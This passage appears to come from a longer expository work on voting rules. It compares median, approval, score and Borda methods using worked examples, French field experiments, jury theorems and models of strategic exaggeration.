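The Borda count picks the option with the best average rank. Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, point out that a voting rule and a statistical estimate have the same form, and replace Borda's mean with the median. Suppose three of five voters rank X first and Y second among four options, while the other two rank Y first and X last. X's average rank is 2.2 and Y's is 1.6, so Y wins the Borda count. The median rank is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so X wins, and the two voters who put X last can't change that. Bassett and Persky show that the median rank is the only method satisfying a majority condition that is also monotonic (moving an option up a ballot never hurts it).

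In Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's *majority judgment*, voters grade every candidate on a scale of words from Excellent to To Reject, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If the number of voters is even, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median. To break a tie, the rule removes the median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians.

Majority judgment isn't consistent across groups. In this example, two groups of three voters grade P and Q.

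| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All six voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's grades | Excellent, Excellent, Poor | Poor, Poor, Poor | Excellent twice, Poor four times |
| P's median | Excellent | Poor | Poor |
| Q's grades | Very Good, Very Good, Very Good | Very Good, Very Poor, Very Poor | Very Good four times, Very Poor twice |
| Q's median | Very Good | Very Poor | Very Good |

Under the median rule, P wins in each group, but Q wins easily when the groups vote together. The median depends only on the grade in the middle of the list, and merging two lists can change that grade a lot. If the grades are added up instead, with one point per step from To Reject (0) to Excellent (6), Q wins by 15 to 14 in the first group, 7 to 6 in the second and so 22 to 20 overall.

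Separability fails too, as Macé shows with three voters. The first grades U Good and V Very Good, the second grades U Poor and V Very Poor, and the third grades both Excellent. V wins, because its median is Very Good and U's is Good. If the third voter changes both grades to To Reject, the medians become Very Poor for V and Poor for U, and U wins. The third voter decides the winner despite having no preference between the two candidates. Dropping the highest and lowest of three grades leaves the median, so the trimmed mean can fail in the same way.

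Osório (2016) argues in *Judgement and Ranking* that dropping the extreme scores wastes a lot of information when a panel has the usual three to five judges. Osório's alternative keeps every score but gives less weight to those further from the mean. When the penalty for distance is severe, this can break monotonicity, meaning that a higher score from one judge can lower the result. In the limiting case, the rule ignores the furthest score altogether. With grades of 5, 6 and 6.9, the 5 is furthest from the mean, and the result is 6.45. If the third judge raises the 6.9 to 7.1, the 7.1 is furthest and is ignored, and the result falls to 5.5. Raising a score can't lower an option's median or approval count.

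Zwicker (2007), in *A voting rule based on the spatial median*, describes approval voting and the Borda count in the same geometrical framework. Each ballot is a point, so with three options a ballot approving X and Z is (1, 0, 1). The mean of the ballots is the list of approval shares, a = (a₁, a₂, a₃). A win for X is the point (1, 0, 0), and its squared distance from the mean ballot is a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + 1 − 2a₁. For Y and Z, only the last term changes, to −2a₂ and −2a₃, so the outcome nearest the mean is the option with the highest approval share.

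Zwicker asks what happens when the mean is replaced by the spatial median, the point with the smallest total unsquared distance to the ballots. For the Borda count, Zwicker's preliminary finding is that the new rule seems harder to manipulate and leaves significantly fewer ties.

On approval ballots, the spatial median can reject an option that a majority approves. Suppose three voters approve only X, and four approve Y, each along with three other options that nobody else approves. Approval voting elects Y by four votes to three. In the spatial median, each ballot pulls with a force of 1, so the three identical ballots can hold the median in place against a force of up to 3. The other four ballots agree on Y but differ on the other options, so they pull in somewhat different directions and their combined force is only 2.97. The median therefore stays exactly on the ballot for X alone, and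 X wins.

### Strength of feeling

Galton wanted every juror to have the same authority, however extreme their view, but utilitarians want the option with the greatest total benefit, so they think a strong preference should outweigh a weak one. Lehtinen takes the utilitarian side but thinks that one person, one vote also requires some limit on how much individual utilities can vary, which a fixed scale provides.

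Brams and Fishburn argued that approval ballots reflect strength of preference, but a single ballot shows very little about it. If a voter values three candidates at 1, u and 0 and approves those above the average of (1 + u)/3, the middle candidate is approved only when u is more than 1/2. The ballot therefore shows only which half of the voter's range that candidate falls in. Over many ballots, though, a candidate whom people rate as a good second choice collects more of these second approvals than one they barely tolerate.

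Lehtinen tested the argument in simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters, running 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions. In the most skewed version, voters whose second choice is x value x in the top half of their range, and voters whose second choice is y value y in the bottom half. If they vote sincerely, the first group always approves x as well as their favourite, and the second group never approves y. If they also consider who is likely to win, about 87% of the first group approve x and about 12% of the second approve y. Approval voting usually elected the candidate with the highest total utility under both kinds of behaviour, but did so less often with 21 voters than with 2,001. Lehtinen suggests that random differences between individuals matter more in small electorates, so averaging would probably help a panel of five even less.

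When strength of feeling was strongly skewed, approval voting elected the Condorcet winner less often. Plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate, also reached very high utilitarian efficiency when voters had some idea how strongly others felt and didn't switch to a second choice they hardly preferred to the worst candidate. Approval voting depended less on that information.

Critics such as Donald Saari and Jill van Newenhizen object that approval voting is indeterminate, because the same preferences can produce different winners. Suppose seven voters rank three candidates as follows.

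- Two rank X first, Y second and Z last.
- Two rank Y first, X second and Z last.
- Two rank Z first, X second and Y last.
- One ranks Z first, Y second and X last.

X beats each of the others by four votes to three, and Z loses to each by the same margin. If everyone approves only their favourite, Z wins with three approvals to two each for X and Y. If the two voters in the second group also approve X, X wins with four. If instead the two voters in the first group also approve Y, Y wins with four. All these ballots are sincere in the usual sense, since nobody approves a candidate without also approving everyone they like better.

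Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill replied to the critics by describing approval voting as responsive. On this view, the second approvals show how much those voters like their second choice, and the winner should change when those approvals change. That is convincing if the voters approve X because they like X nearly as much as Y, but less so if they do it only because they fear Z. The ballots are identical either way, so the dispute depends on why voters put their cut-offs where they do.

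### The French field experiments

French researchers have run several tests of these rules alongside real presidential elections. *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections* (Laslier, 2009) describes the approval voting test of 21 April 2002. The team wrote to all registered voters at six polling stations, one in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and five in the town of Orsay. On election day they put booths and ballot boxes next to the official ones. After casting their official vote, people could approve any number of the 16 candidates.

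Of the 3,346 people who voted, 2,597 (78%) took part in the experiment. They approved 3.15 candidates on average. The most common number was three, approved by 783 people, and only 287 approved exactly one. The ballots showed overlaps in support that can't be seen when each person votes for one candidate. In Gy, 62 people approved Bruno Mégret, who had broken away from Jean-Marie Le Pen's party, and 44 of them also approved Le Pen. The official percentages printed for Gy in Laslier's paper add up to 109, so they are too unreliable for a careful comparison with the approvals there. But across the whole experiment, approval voting did change the order of the candidates.

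People chose whether to take part, their ballots had no effect on the result, and the researchers knew nothing about them beyond their ballots. The ballots may therefore misrepresent both the electorate and how people would vote in a real election.

In a pilot with students at Sciences Po in Paris in January 2002, grades on a scale from 0 to 10 averaged 2.21, and about half of the 6,120 grades were zeros. Many ballots had both zeros and blanks, although the instructions counted a blank as zero, so some students probably meant different things by them. Laslier argues that averaging only the grades given would be worse than counting blanks as zeros, because an obscure candidate's supporters are more likely to know the candidate than opponents are. On an approval ballot, a blank means no approval.

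In 2012, voters in three municipalities tried approval voting and three grading scales. *Vote par approbation, vote par note* reports that, after correcting for who took part, approval voting ranked the candidates differently from the official vote, and the difference was larger under all three grading scales. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) analyses the same election. It distinguishes "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings for or against them, from "inclusive" ones, whom many people like without necessarily feeling strongly. Inclusive candidates did better under the tested rules than in the official vote, and exclusive ones did worse.

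The 2012 design couldn't separate the effects of scale and town, because different towns used different scales. A blank also counted as 0 even when the scale went down to −1, which raised the averages of little-known candidates. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, fixed both problems at the 2017 election. They counted blanks as the lowest grade and randomly assigned different ballots to participants at the same polling stations. Every participant cast an approval ballot and a graded one.

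In Strasbourg, 1,016 participants used scales of three or four grades, with or without a negative grade. The table gives average grades for some of the eleven candidates on the three-grade scales. The averages in the right-hand column have 1 added, so the two columns would match if voters cared only about the order of the grades.

| Candidate | Grades 0, 1, 2 | Grades −1, 0, 1, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
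| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Minor candidates gained most from the negative grade. Voters who didn't support them were less willing to give them the lowest grade when it was −1 than when it was 0. Most of Le Pen's opponents gave her the lowest grade either way. First place also changed, from Mélenchon to Hamon. The two columns come from different groups of about 250 people each, so chance may explain the change in first place, but it would not easily explain the size of Hamon's rise. The outcome of a rule that adds grades therefore depends on what the numbers on the ballot mean to voters.

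The length of the scale mattered less. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 661 participants cast an approval ballot and then graded the candidates from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. As a share of the maximum, Macron's score was 0.48 on approvals, 0.48 on the shorter scale and 0.45 on the longer one, and Le Pen's was 0.12, 0.13 and 0.11. Mélenchon came first on all three. The main exceptions to this similarity were little-known candidates such as Jean Lassalle, whose score rose from 0.05 on approvals to 0.10 on the shorter scale and 0.12 on the longer one.

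Despite this stability, the scores recorded a good deal of information that the approvals missed. On the 0 to 3 scale, 40% of the people who didn't approve Macron gave him a 1 or a 2, compared with 7% for Le Pen. But 44% of those who did approve Macron gave him a 1 or a 2 instead of a 3. The first effect raised his score relative to the approval count, the second lowered it, and they roughly cancelled out. Baujard and colleagues warn that this balance may not hold in other elections.

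Many voters also did not use the whole scale. Every approval ballot with at least one approval and one blank uses the full range, but only 84% of participants used it when grading from 0 to 3, and 65% when grading from 0 to 5. Nearly everyone gave some candidate the lowest grade, so those who didn't use the full range were people who thought no candidate deserved the highest. On the 0 to 5 scale, a voter whose highest grade is 3 can have at most 60% as much influence on the gap between two candidates as a voter who uses the full range. Baujard and colleagues consider this a serious defect in longer scales, because it makes citizens' votes count unequally. They expect more strategic behaviour if a country adopted such a rule and parties and the media explained it.

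Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for graded voting, sees the same behaviour as people "abstaining just a bit" and leaving more of the decision to others. Rescaling each ballot to the full range would restore equal influence but override that choice. If a voter thinks every candidate is poor, rescaling gives the least poor one the top grade.

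## Approvals as evidence about the right answer

In the French experiments, two people could disagree about Macron without either being mistaken, but members of a grant committee who all want to fund the proposal most likely to succeed can be mistaken. They share a goal and differ only in what they know. Their approvals are therefore evidence about which proposal is most likely to succeed, and the best voting rule is the one that picks that proposal most often.

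The French mathematician Condorcet proved the founding result, the jury theorem, in 1785. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) gives a modern statement. The theorem assumes that two options are equally likely to be right, and that each of n voters independently picks the right one with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. The probability that the majority is right then rises with n and tends to 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time on a panel of five, 73% on a panel of nine and 98% on a panel of 101.

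If p is 0.4 instead, the panel of 101 is wrong 98% of the time, so the theorem needs competent voters. It also needs independent ones, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two requirements are in fundamental tension. Suppose all the voters read the same review, which is misleading in one case out of five. They are right 70% of the time when the review is sound and 30% when it misleads, or 62% overall. Over all cases they are competent but not independent, because one voter's mistake makes it more likely that the review was misleading and that the others are wrong too. When the review is misleading, they are independent but not competent. However many of them vote, the majority is right in at most about 80% of cases.

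### Copying a rival rule's ballots

Condorcet's theorem covers two options. With more than two, voters who share a goal also have to decide how to use the ballot. A ballot matters only when the other ballots are nearly tied. Because a near tie gives information too, a voter may do better than by naming the option that their own evidence favours.

*Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2016) studies elections with three candidates, a, b and c. The true state of the world determines how good each candidate is, and all voters would agree on the best one if they knew the state. Each voter sees only a private signal, drawn independently given the state. A strategy assigns a ballot, or a lottery over ballots, to each signal. A strategy that everyone uses is an equilibrium if no single voter could raise the voters' shared expected benefit by departing from it.

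Each rule in the comparison has two settings, A and B, with 0 ≤ A ≤ B ≤ 1. Every ballot gives one of the three candidates 1 point, another 0, and the third either A or B.

| Rule | A | B | Points on a ballot | Possible ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Negative voting (oppose one candidate) | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Borda count | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 6 |
| Approval voting | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0 | 6 |
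| An example with two middle scores | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1, 0.3, 0 or 1, 0.7, 0 | 12 |

By their Proposition 1, the best equilibrium under approval voting is at least as good as any equilibrium under plurality or negative voting, whatever the size of the electorate. Approval voters can copy any plurality strategy by approving one candidate each, and any negative strategy by approving two, so the best approval strategy does at least as well as any strategy under the other two rules. That best strategy is also an equilibrium, as the economist Andrew McLennan observed in 1998. If one voter could gain by departing from it, all the voters could gain by making the same departure with a small probability, and the strategy would not have been the best.

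Approval voters can't give half a point, so they can't copy a Borda ballot exactly. In Proposition 2, they match it on average by randomising their approvals. A voter who would have given the points 1, X and 0 always approves their first candidate and approves their second with probability X, so the expected points are unchanged. Random cut-offs work the same way. Suppose the best candidate gains an expected 0.05 points per voter on a rival. With 1,000 voters the expected lead is 50, and the randomisation and differences in signals together give it a standard deviation of at most 32. With 10,000 voters the expected lead is 500 and the standard deviation is at most 100. Ahn and Oliveros conclude that if any rule with A and B strictly between 0 and 1 finds the best candidate almost surely in large electorates, approval voting also has equilibria that do.

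The coin tosses can distort the result in a small panel. If five voters all give X 1 point, Y half a point and Z nothing, X wins the Borda count by 5 to 2.5. With coin tosses, Y gets between zero and five approvals, and it ties with X in one panel out of 32. Proposition 2 therefore has little bearing on a committee of five.

Both propositions also concern the best equilibria, and voters may settle on a worse one. Ahn and Oliveros point to an earlier model by Goertz and Maniquet in which approval voting has inferior equilibria even in the limit. The rival rules also don't include score voting, which lets voters choose their grades freely. The logic of Proposition 1 favours score voting over approval voting, since a voter who uses only the two ends of the scale is casting an approval ballot.

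A free scale can let evaluators show how strong their evidence is, as an example with two options illustrates. Some evaluators have strong evidence and are right 90% of the time, while others have weak evidence and are right 60% of the time. If their evidence is independent, their log odds add, with ln 9 = 2.20 for a strong evaluator and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for a weak one. If the strong evaluators put a full point between the options and the weak ones 0.18 of a point, the sum rule picks the option that the pooled evidence favours. One strong evaluator then correctly outweighs four weak ones who disagree. With approvals, the weak evaluators can vote as if they were strong, abstain by approving both options, or vote by tossing a biased coin, and each of these loses information. But the model contains no gross errors, so a full-point gap always means strong evidence. That cannot be assumed for the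 earlier panel of five, which included a stray 100.

### A majority that can't agree

Approval voting does better still in the model in *One Person, Many Votes* (Bouton and Castanheira, 2012), where most voters share a goal but a united minority opposes them. The majority wants A if the state is a and B if it is b, and prefers either to C, which the minority always votes for. Majority voters have private evidence, so some lean towards A and others towards B, and each knows they may be wrong.

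An earlier version, Bouton and Castanheira (2008), gives figures for a minority of 40%. When B is the better candidate, 36% of the electorate lean towards B and 24% towards A. The table shows the share of the electorate voting for each candidate in that case.

| | Everyone names their favourite | The majority unites behind A | Approval equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 60% | 44.5% |
| B | 36% | 0% | 49.7% |
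| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Winner | C | A | B |

In the approval equilibrium, 57% of the majority voters approve both A and B. If fewer did, C would become a threat, and more of them would add their second choice. If more did, C would no longer be a threat, A and B would be tied, and voters would drop their second choice to help decide between them. Bouton and Castanheira prove that this is the only equilibrium, and that in a large electorate the better candidate almost surely wins. Under plurality, the outcomes in the other two columns are both possible.

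Uncertainty removes the indeterminacy that critics of approval voting complain about, because A's supporters here want B to win if B is better. The published version requires a strong enough common interest, so the result doesn't apply to voters whose rankings no evidence could change.

*Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) studies the problem in small electorates and in the laboratory. It proves that expected welfare is strictly higher under approval voting than under plurality, because some voters approve two candidates. Both kinds of plurality outcome, the split and the blind agreement, occurred in the laboratory elections.

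### When counting is the best estimate

A statistician would instead ask which option, if it were the right one, would make the ballots most probable. That option is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, gives a simple case in which it is the option with the most approvals. Every voter approves the right option with probability p, which is above 1/2, and each other option with probability 1/2. All these approvals are independent. If x is the right option, a ballot that approves x is p/(1 − p) times as probable as the same ballot without x, so each approval multiplies the likelihood of x by that factor. With p = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so if one option has two more approvals than another, its likelihood is 1.5² = 2.25 times as high.

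A scoring rule gives each option x a number of points, S(v, x), for each ballot v, and adds them up. If voters err independently, the probability of all the ballots together is a product, and its logarithm is a sum, so the logarithm of each ballot's probability can serve as its points. Pivato shows that a rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of errors exactly when it is a *balanced* scoring rule, meaning that the sum of e to the power S(v, x) over all possible ballots is the same for every option. Approval voting with three options is balanced because four of the eight possible ballots approve any given option and four don't, so the sum is always 4e + 4.

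The theorem guarantees that some model of errors exists, but not that it is believable. Pivato also looks at the median of reports on a bounded scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chance of a report might fall a hundredfold for every 50 points it lies from the truth. With 500 voters, the median would then be the most probable value only for someone who was already about 95% sure that the truth lay within ten points of 50. As in the expert surveys, voters judging something near the top of the scale err mostly downwards, but here the median is too low as well as the mean.

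A panel may want only a good option, not necessarily the best. Suppose each option is equally likely to be good or bad, and each voter independently misjudges it 30% of the time. An option with three approvals out of five then has a 70% chance of being good, and one with four has a 93% chance. Pivato shows that choosing the most approved option is right in this setting for any error rate below a half. This justification seems more useful for a real panel because it doesn't require voters to approve the inferior options at random.

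Pivato calls the assumption that voters' errors are independent highly unrealistic. Dropping it altogether doesn't help, because Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that any voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate if voters' errors may be correlated in any way. Pivato also thinks that researchers usually work backwards, contriving a model to justify a familiar rule when they should start from how voters actually err.

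### What the count leaves out

Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, consider voters who must each approve exactly k options. In the online game EteRNA, for example, players approve up to eight RNA designs, and a laboratory makes the designs with the most approvals. Procaccia and Shah assume that the options have a true ranking. Each voter has a private ranking, which is a noisy copy of the true one, and approves the top k options in it. The probability of a private ranking shrinks by a fixed factor for every unit of distance from the true ranking.

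The answer depends on how one measures distance. If it is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, the most approved options are exactly the most likely to be best, at every level of noise. Under four other common measures this can fail. Suppose five voters approve two options each:

- Two approve b and c.
- One approves a and d.
- One approves a and b.
- One approves a and c.

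Options a, b and c have three approvals each, but under three of the measures, at any noise level, b and c are more likely than a to be the best. One of a's approvals came from a voter who also approved d, which nobody else approved. A plain count ignores which options were approved together. When k is 1, or when voters approve all the options but one, the count loses no such information and is optimal under mild conditions.

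The loss from counting approvals was small in practice. Procaccia and Shah used data in which online workers had ranked four pictures by the number of dots in them, or four positions of a sliding puzzle by their distance from the solution. They treated each worker's top two as approvals. A rule that learned the pattern of errors from 90% of the data found the best option more often than counting did, but by at most 4.5%. The rule had to estimate the probabilities of only six possible ballots. With three approvals among ten options there would be 120, and a panel would rarely have enough past cases to estimate them.

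When voters choose how many options to approve, the number can also be evidence of how much they know. In an example from Allouche and colleagues, people hear a recording and approve the languages it might be. Someone who approves only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also approves Persian and Turkish. Allouche and colleagues derive two ways of weighting ballots by size. One gives each approval on a ballot with j approvals a weight of 1/j, and follows from a model in which a ballot's distance from the truth depends on the proportion of its approvals that are wrong.

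The other method estimates each voter's reliability from the number of options they approve. Suppose a voter judges each of m options correctly with probability p. They then approve the right option with probability p and each of the m − 1 wrong ones with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of approvals is p + (m − 1)(1 − p), or (m − 1) − (m − 2)p. Setting this equal to the actual number of approvals, j, and solving for p gives the estimate (m − 1 − j)/(m − 2). The voter's weight is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], using this estimate for p.

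Here are five voters choosing among eight languages.

| Voter | Approves | Weight 1/j | Weight from estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arabic, Hebrew | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 2 | Arabic, Turkish | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Persian, Kurdish, Urdu, Pashto | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | Persian, Kurdish, Urdu, Hindi | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | Persian, Hebrew, Pashto, Hindi | 0.25 | 0 |

Persian wins the plain count by three approvals to two. With weights of 1/j, Arabic wins with a score of 1, against 0.75 each for Persian and Hebrew. With weights based on estimated reliability, Arabic wins with 3.22, against 1.61 for Hebrew. Persian scores zero because a voter who approves half of the options is treated as if tossing a coin. A ballot with five approvals would count against the options on it.

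Allouche and colleagues tested both weightings on three sets of questions, about animals, textures and spoken languages, with six or eight possible answers each. An option picked at random from a short ballot was correct more often than one from a long ballot. Weights of 1/j did slightly better than the plain count, mainly with few voters. The reliability weights did clearly better on animals and languages, especially with many voters, but not on textures, perhaps because a single ballot gives little information about a voter's reliability.

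They name two ways the method can fail. Voters may approve a single option without knowing anything, or many ignorant voters may be confident while the experts hesitate. As with accuracy weights, such failures are damaging. A ballot with one approval has an estimated reliability of exactly 1 and would get infinite weight, so the method has to cap the reliability. With a cap of 0.99, the weight is 4.6, and one careless voter who ticks a single language outweighs two who ticked Arabic and something else.

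### Committees and outlying ballots

When a panel picks several options at once, a rule can also use the combinations on the ballots. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise*, assume that there is one correct committee of k members, and that a ballot becomes less probable the further it is from that committee. They call a rule robust against a measure of distance if, with enough ballots, it finds the correct committee under every model of this kind. They compare, among others:

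- the modal committee rule, which elects the committee that appears most often as a complete ballot;
- approval voting, which elects the k candidates with the most approvals;
- the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve.

In the large class of rules studied, only the modal committee rule is robust under every measure of distance. Approval voting comes next, and is robust as long as ballots near the correct committee don't favour an outsider over a true member. Chamberlin–Courant is the least robust of the rules compared. However, every nontrivial rule in the class is robust under the four standard measures.

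This ranking holds for an unlimited number of ballots and can mislead for a panel of ordinary size. Suppose 50 voters choose five of 20 candidates, and each voter judges each candidate correctly 80% of the time. A ballot is completely right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so in 56% of such panels nobody submits the correct committee and the modal rule can't single it out. Approval voting almost never fails here, since a true member gets about 40 approvals and an outsider about ten. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that approval voting is the maximum-likelihood rule for errors of this kind, but leave open how many ballots each rule needs. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) takes the same approach to choosing public projects. It assumes that all residents would value the projects identically if they knew the truth, and it leaves for future work the question of strategic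 behaviour when projects differ in cost.

A panel could instead discard whole ballots that look out of line. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *On Choosing Committees Based on Approval Votes in the Presence of Outliers*, look for the committee and the group of at least n* voters that agree best with each other, and ignore everyone else. In their toy example, all the voters but one approve the same k candidates and the last approves all the others, so dropping that ballot leaves perfect agreement. Finding the best ballots to drop is NP-complete, even if every voter approves exactly three candidates and every candidate has exactly three approvals, so no known method is fast on all large cases. A small panel can try every possibility, since there are only 36 ways to drop two ballots out of nine.

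Dropping outlying ballots is mostly pointless when there is a single winner. The best ballots to drop for any option are ones that don't approve it, so the option with the most approvals still wins, or at worst ties. Dropping ballots can do harm when electing a committee. Suppose six voters are electing two of three candidates, P, Q and R. Three voters approve all of them, one approves P and Q, and two approve only R. R has five approvals, and P and Q have four each. If the two ballots that disagree most with the rest are dropped, all the remaining voters approve P and Q, so those two are elected and R is left out despite having the most approvals.

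## Evaluators who exaggerate on purpose

Rules that discard the ballots furthest from the rest are suited to evaluators who make mistakes. But an evaluator who knows the rule can adapt to it. The simplest way is to overstate, which means giving a more extreme score than they believe is right in order to move the result.

Suppose that evaluator 5 on the original panel sincerely prefers Y. The other four each score X six points above Y, and evaluator 5 scores Y six points above X, so X wins by 18 points if everybody is honest. If evaluator 5 instead gives Y 100 and X 0, Y wins by 76. If the other four then give X 100 and Y 0, X wins by 300. Every score is now at an end of the scale, so nobody can exaggerate further, and the sum amounts to a majority vote, which X wins four to one.

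Here the panel picks X when everybody is honest or everybody exaggerates, but picks Y when only one evaluator exaggerates. Honest evaluators therefore lose influence under the sum rule, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

With two options, an evaluator never does worse by giving the favourite the top grade and the other the bottom grade. With three, the hard part is grading the middle one. Suppose a voter in a large election can give grades from 0 to 10 and values X at 10, Y at 6 and Z at 0. An extra point for Y matters only if Y is nearly tied for first place. Let p be the chance of a near tie between X and Y, and q the chance of one between Y and Z. In a near tie with X, the point may make Y win instead of X, and the voter loses 4. In a near tie with Z, it may make Y win instead of Z, and the voter gains 6. The expected gain from each point is therefore proportional to 6q − 4p.

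One ballot among thousands hardly changes p or q, so the tenth point given to Y is worth as much as the first. The voter should give Y all ten points if 6q is larger than 4p, and none if it is smaller. The honest score of 6 is as good as 10 or 0 only when 6q equals 4p.

### Large electorates

Roger Myerson and Robert Weber introduced this way of modelling large elections in 1993. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, use it to compare additive rules, in which each ballot gives points to the candidates and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it doesn't give every candidate the same points and isn't a weighted average of other allowed ballots. The ballot (10, 6, 0) is not extremal, because it is 60% of (10, 10, 0) plus 40% of (10, 0, 0). With three candidates and grades from 0 to 10, only six of the 1,331 possible ballots are extremal, namely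 those that use both 0 and 10 and no other grade.

Their theorem shows that if the extremal ballots of two additive rules differ only by a constant factor, then in large elections every equilibrium under one rule has a matching equilibrium under the other, with the same likely winners and the same expectations about which candidates might tie. The six extremal ballots above are the approval ballots multiplied by ten, so score voting among strategic voters is equivalent to approval voting.

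The proof swaps ballots without changing the totals. Suppose 1,000 voters with the same preferences all cast (10, 6, 0) in equilibrium, which gives Y 6,000 points. If 600 of them switch to (10, 10, 0) and 400 to (10, 0, 0), Y still gets 6,000, and X and Z get what they had before. The chances of ties don't change, so nobody else has a reason to vote differently. The 1,000 voters don't lose either, because (10, 6, 0) could be a best ballot for them only if the two extremal ballots were equally good. Repeating the swap for every other group leaves an equilibrium with only extremal ballots. Ahn and Oliveros used the same method when they let approval voters copy a Borda ballot by approving their second choice at random.

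A rule can therefore offer many more ballots without giving strategic voters any new power. Under cumulative voting, each voter might divide ten points among the candidates. The only extremal ballots give all ten to one candidate, so the rule is equivalent to plurality voting, and any candidate who would not lose every head-to-head vote can win in some equilibrium. Núñez and Laslier also show that adding more and more ballots to a rule without exceeding its maximum grade eventually makes it equivalent to approval voting.

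The theorem doesn't predict that real voters will use only the ends of the scale. In the French experiments many people gave middling grades, but their ballots had no effect on who became president, so the voters had no reason to exaggerate. The theorem also doesn't cover an electorate in which only some voters are strategic. Score voting gives those voters more weight, as in the panel of five. With approval ballots, an honest voter who approves just one of the two leading candidates has as much influence on which of them wins as a strategic voter does.

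Approval voters can still choose their cut-off strategically. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, finds the best ballot when each vote has a tiny chance of going unrecorded. The voter needs to predict only the winner and the runner-up. They should approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. The voter with the values 10, 6 and 0 for X, Y and Z approves X alone if they expect X to win and Y to come second, but approves X and Y if they expect Y to win and Z to come second.

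It follows that the expected winner would beat every rival head to head. Call the expected winner W and the runner-up V. Everyone who prefers W to V approves W, and everyone else approves V, so if W finishes ahead of V, more than half of the voters approve W and fewer than half approve V. Only the voters who prefer another candidate to W approve that candidate, and all of them do. These other candidates finish behind V, so fewer than half of the voters prefer any one of them to W. Under sincere approval voting, the winner can lose to a rival head to head.

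Strength of feeling doesn't matter in this result, so a voter who likes Y almost as much as X votes the same way as one who barely prefers Y to Z. It did affect the ballots in Lehtinen's simulations, because voters were uncertain which candidates would be in contention and had to weigh the possibilities.

On a panel with a fixed cut-off, the same kind of strategy can restore information that the cut-off discards. In the earlier example, where A beat B by five approvals to four at a cut-off of 62, four evaluators had given A 63 and B 95. If those four lower their score for A by two points, to 61, B wins by four approvals to one, and the panel picks the option that most of its members prefer.

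Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules and estimated how often a group of voters could gain by jointly voting insincerely. Approval voting, score voting and the Borda count were among the most vulnerable rules. The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. This doesn't conflict with Laslier's result, because a simulation has to give each voter one sincere ballot to start from. A voter who moves the approval cut-off then counts as strategic, even if the new ballot also respects their ranking.

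### A panel of seven

The equivalence between score voting and approval voting fails in small electorates, and most panels are small. Núñez and Laslier show this with an example that has seven voters, three candidates (here P, Q and R) and grades of 0, 1 or 2.

| Voters | Value of P, Q, R | Grades for P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Two | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| One | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 2 |
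| One | 0, 3, 6 | 0, then 0, 1 or 2 at random, then 2 |

P and R each have 6 points, and Q has 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. Consider one of the two voters who like Q best and give R the middle grade.

| Grade for R | Result | Expected value to the voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P wins, or ties with Q one time in three | 1.00 |
| 1 | P and R tie, and Q joins them one time in three | 1.11 |
| 2 | R wins | 1.00 |

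The middle grade is strictly the best because one point brings R level with P, while a second would put R ahead and end Q's chances. In a large election, by contrast, each point adds the same tiny chance of changing the winner.

The gain is small, and the voter needs to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote. The exception also applies only to middling candidates. Under score voting, a voter in a panel of any size can't lose by giving their favourite the highest grade and the candidate they like least the lowest. Núñez and Laslier found in an earlier working paper, *Overstating* (2010), that a longer scale doesn't significantly alter the set of possible winners in small electorates either. So a longer scale mainly helps a panel whose members report honestly.

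### When the median removes the incentive

The median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate when the panel is choosing a point on a line, such as a temperature or a sum of money, and every member's preferences are single-peaked. That is, each member has an ideal point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

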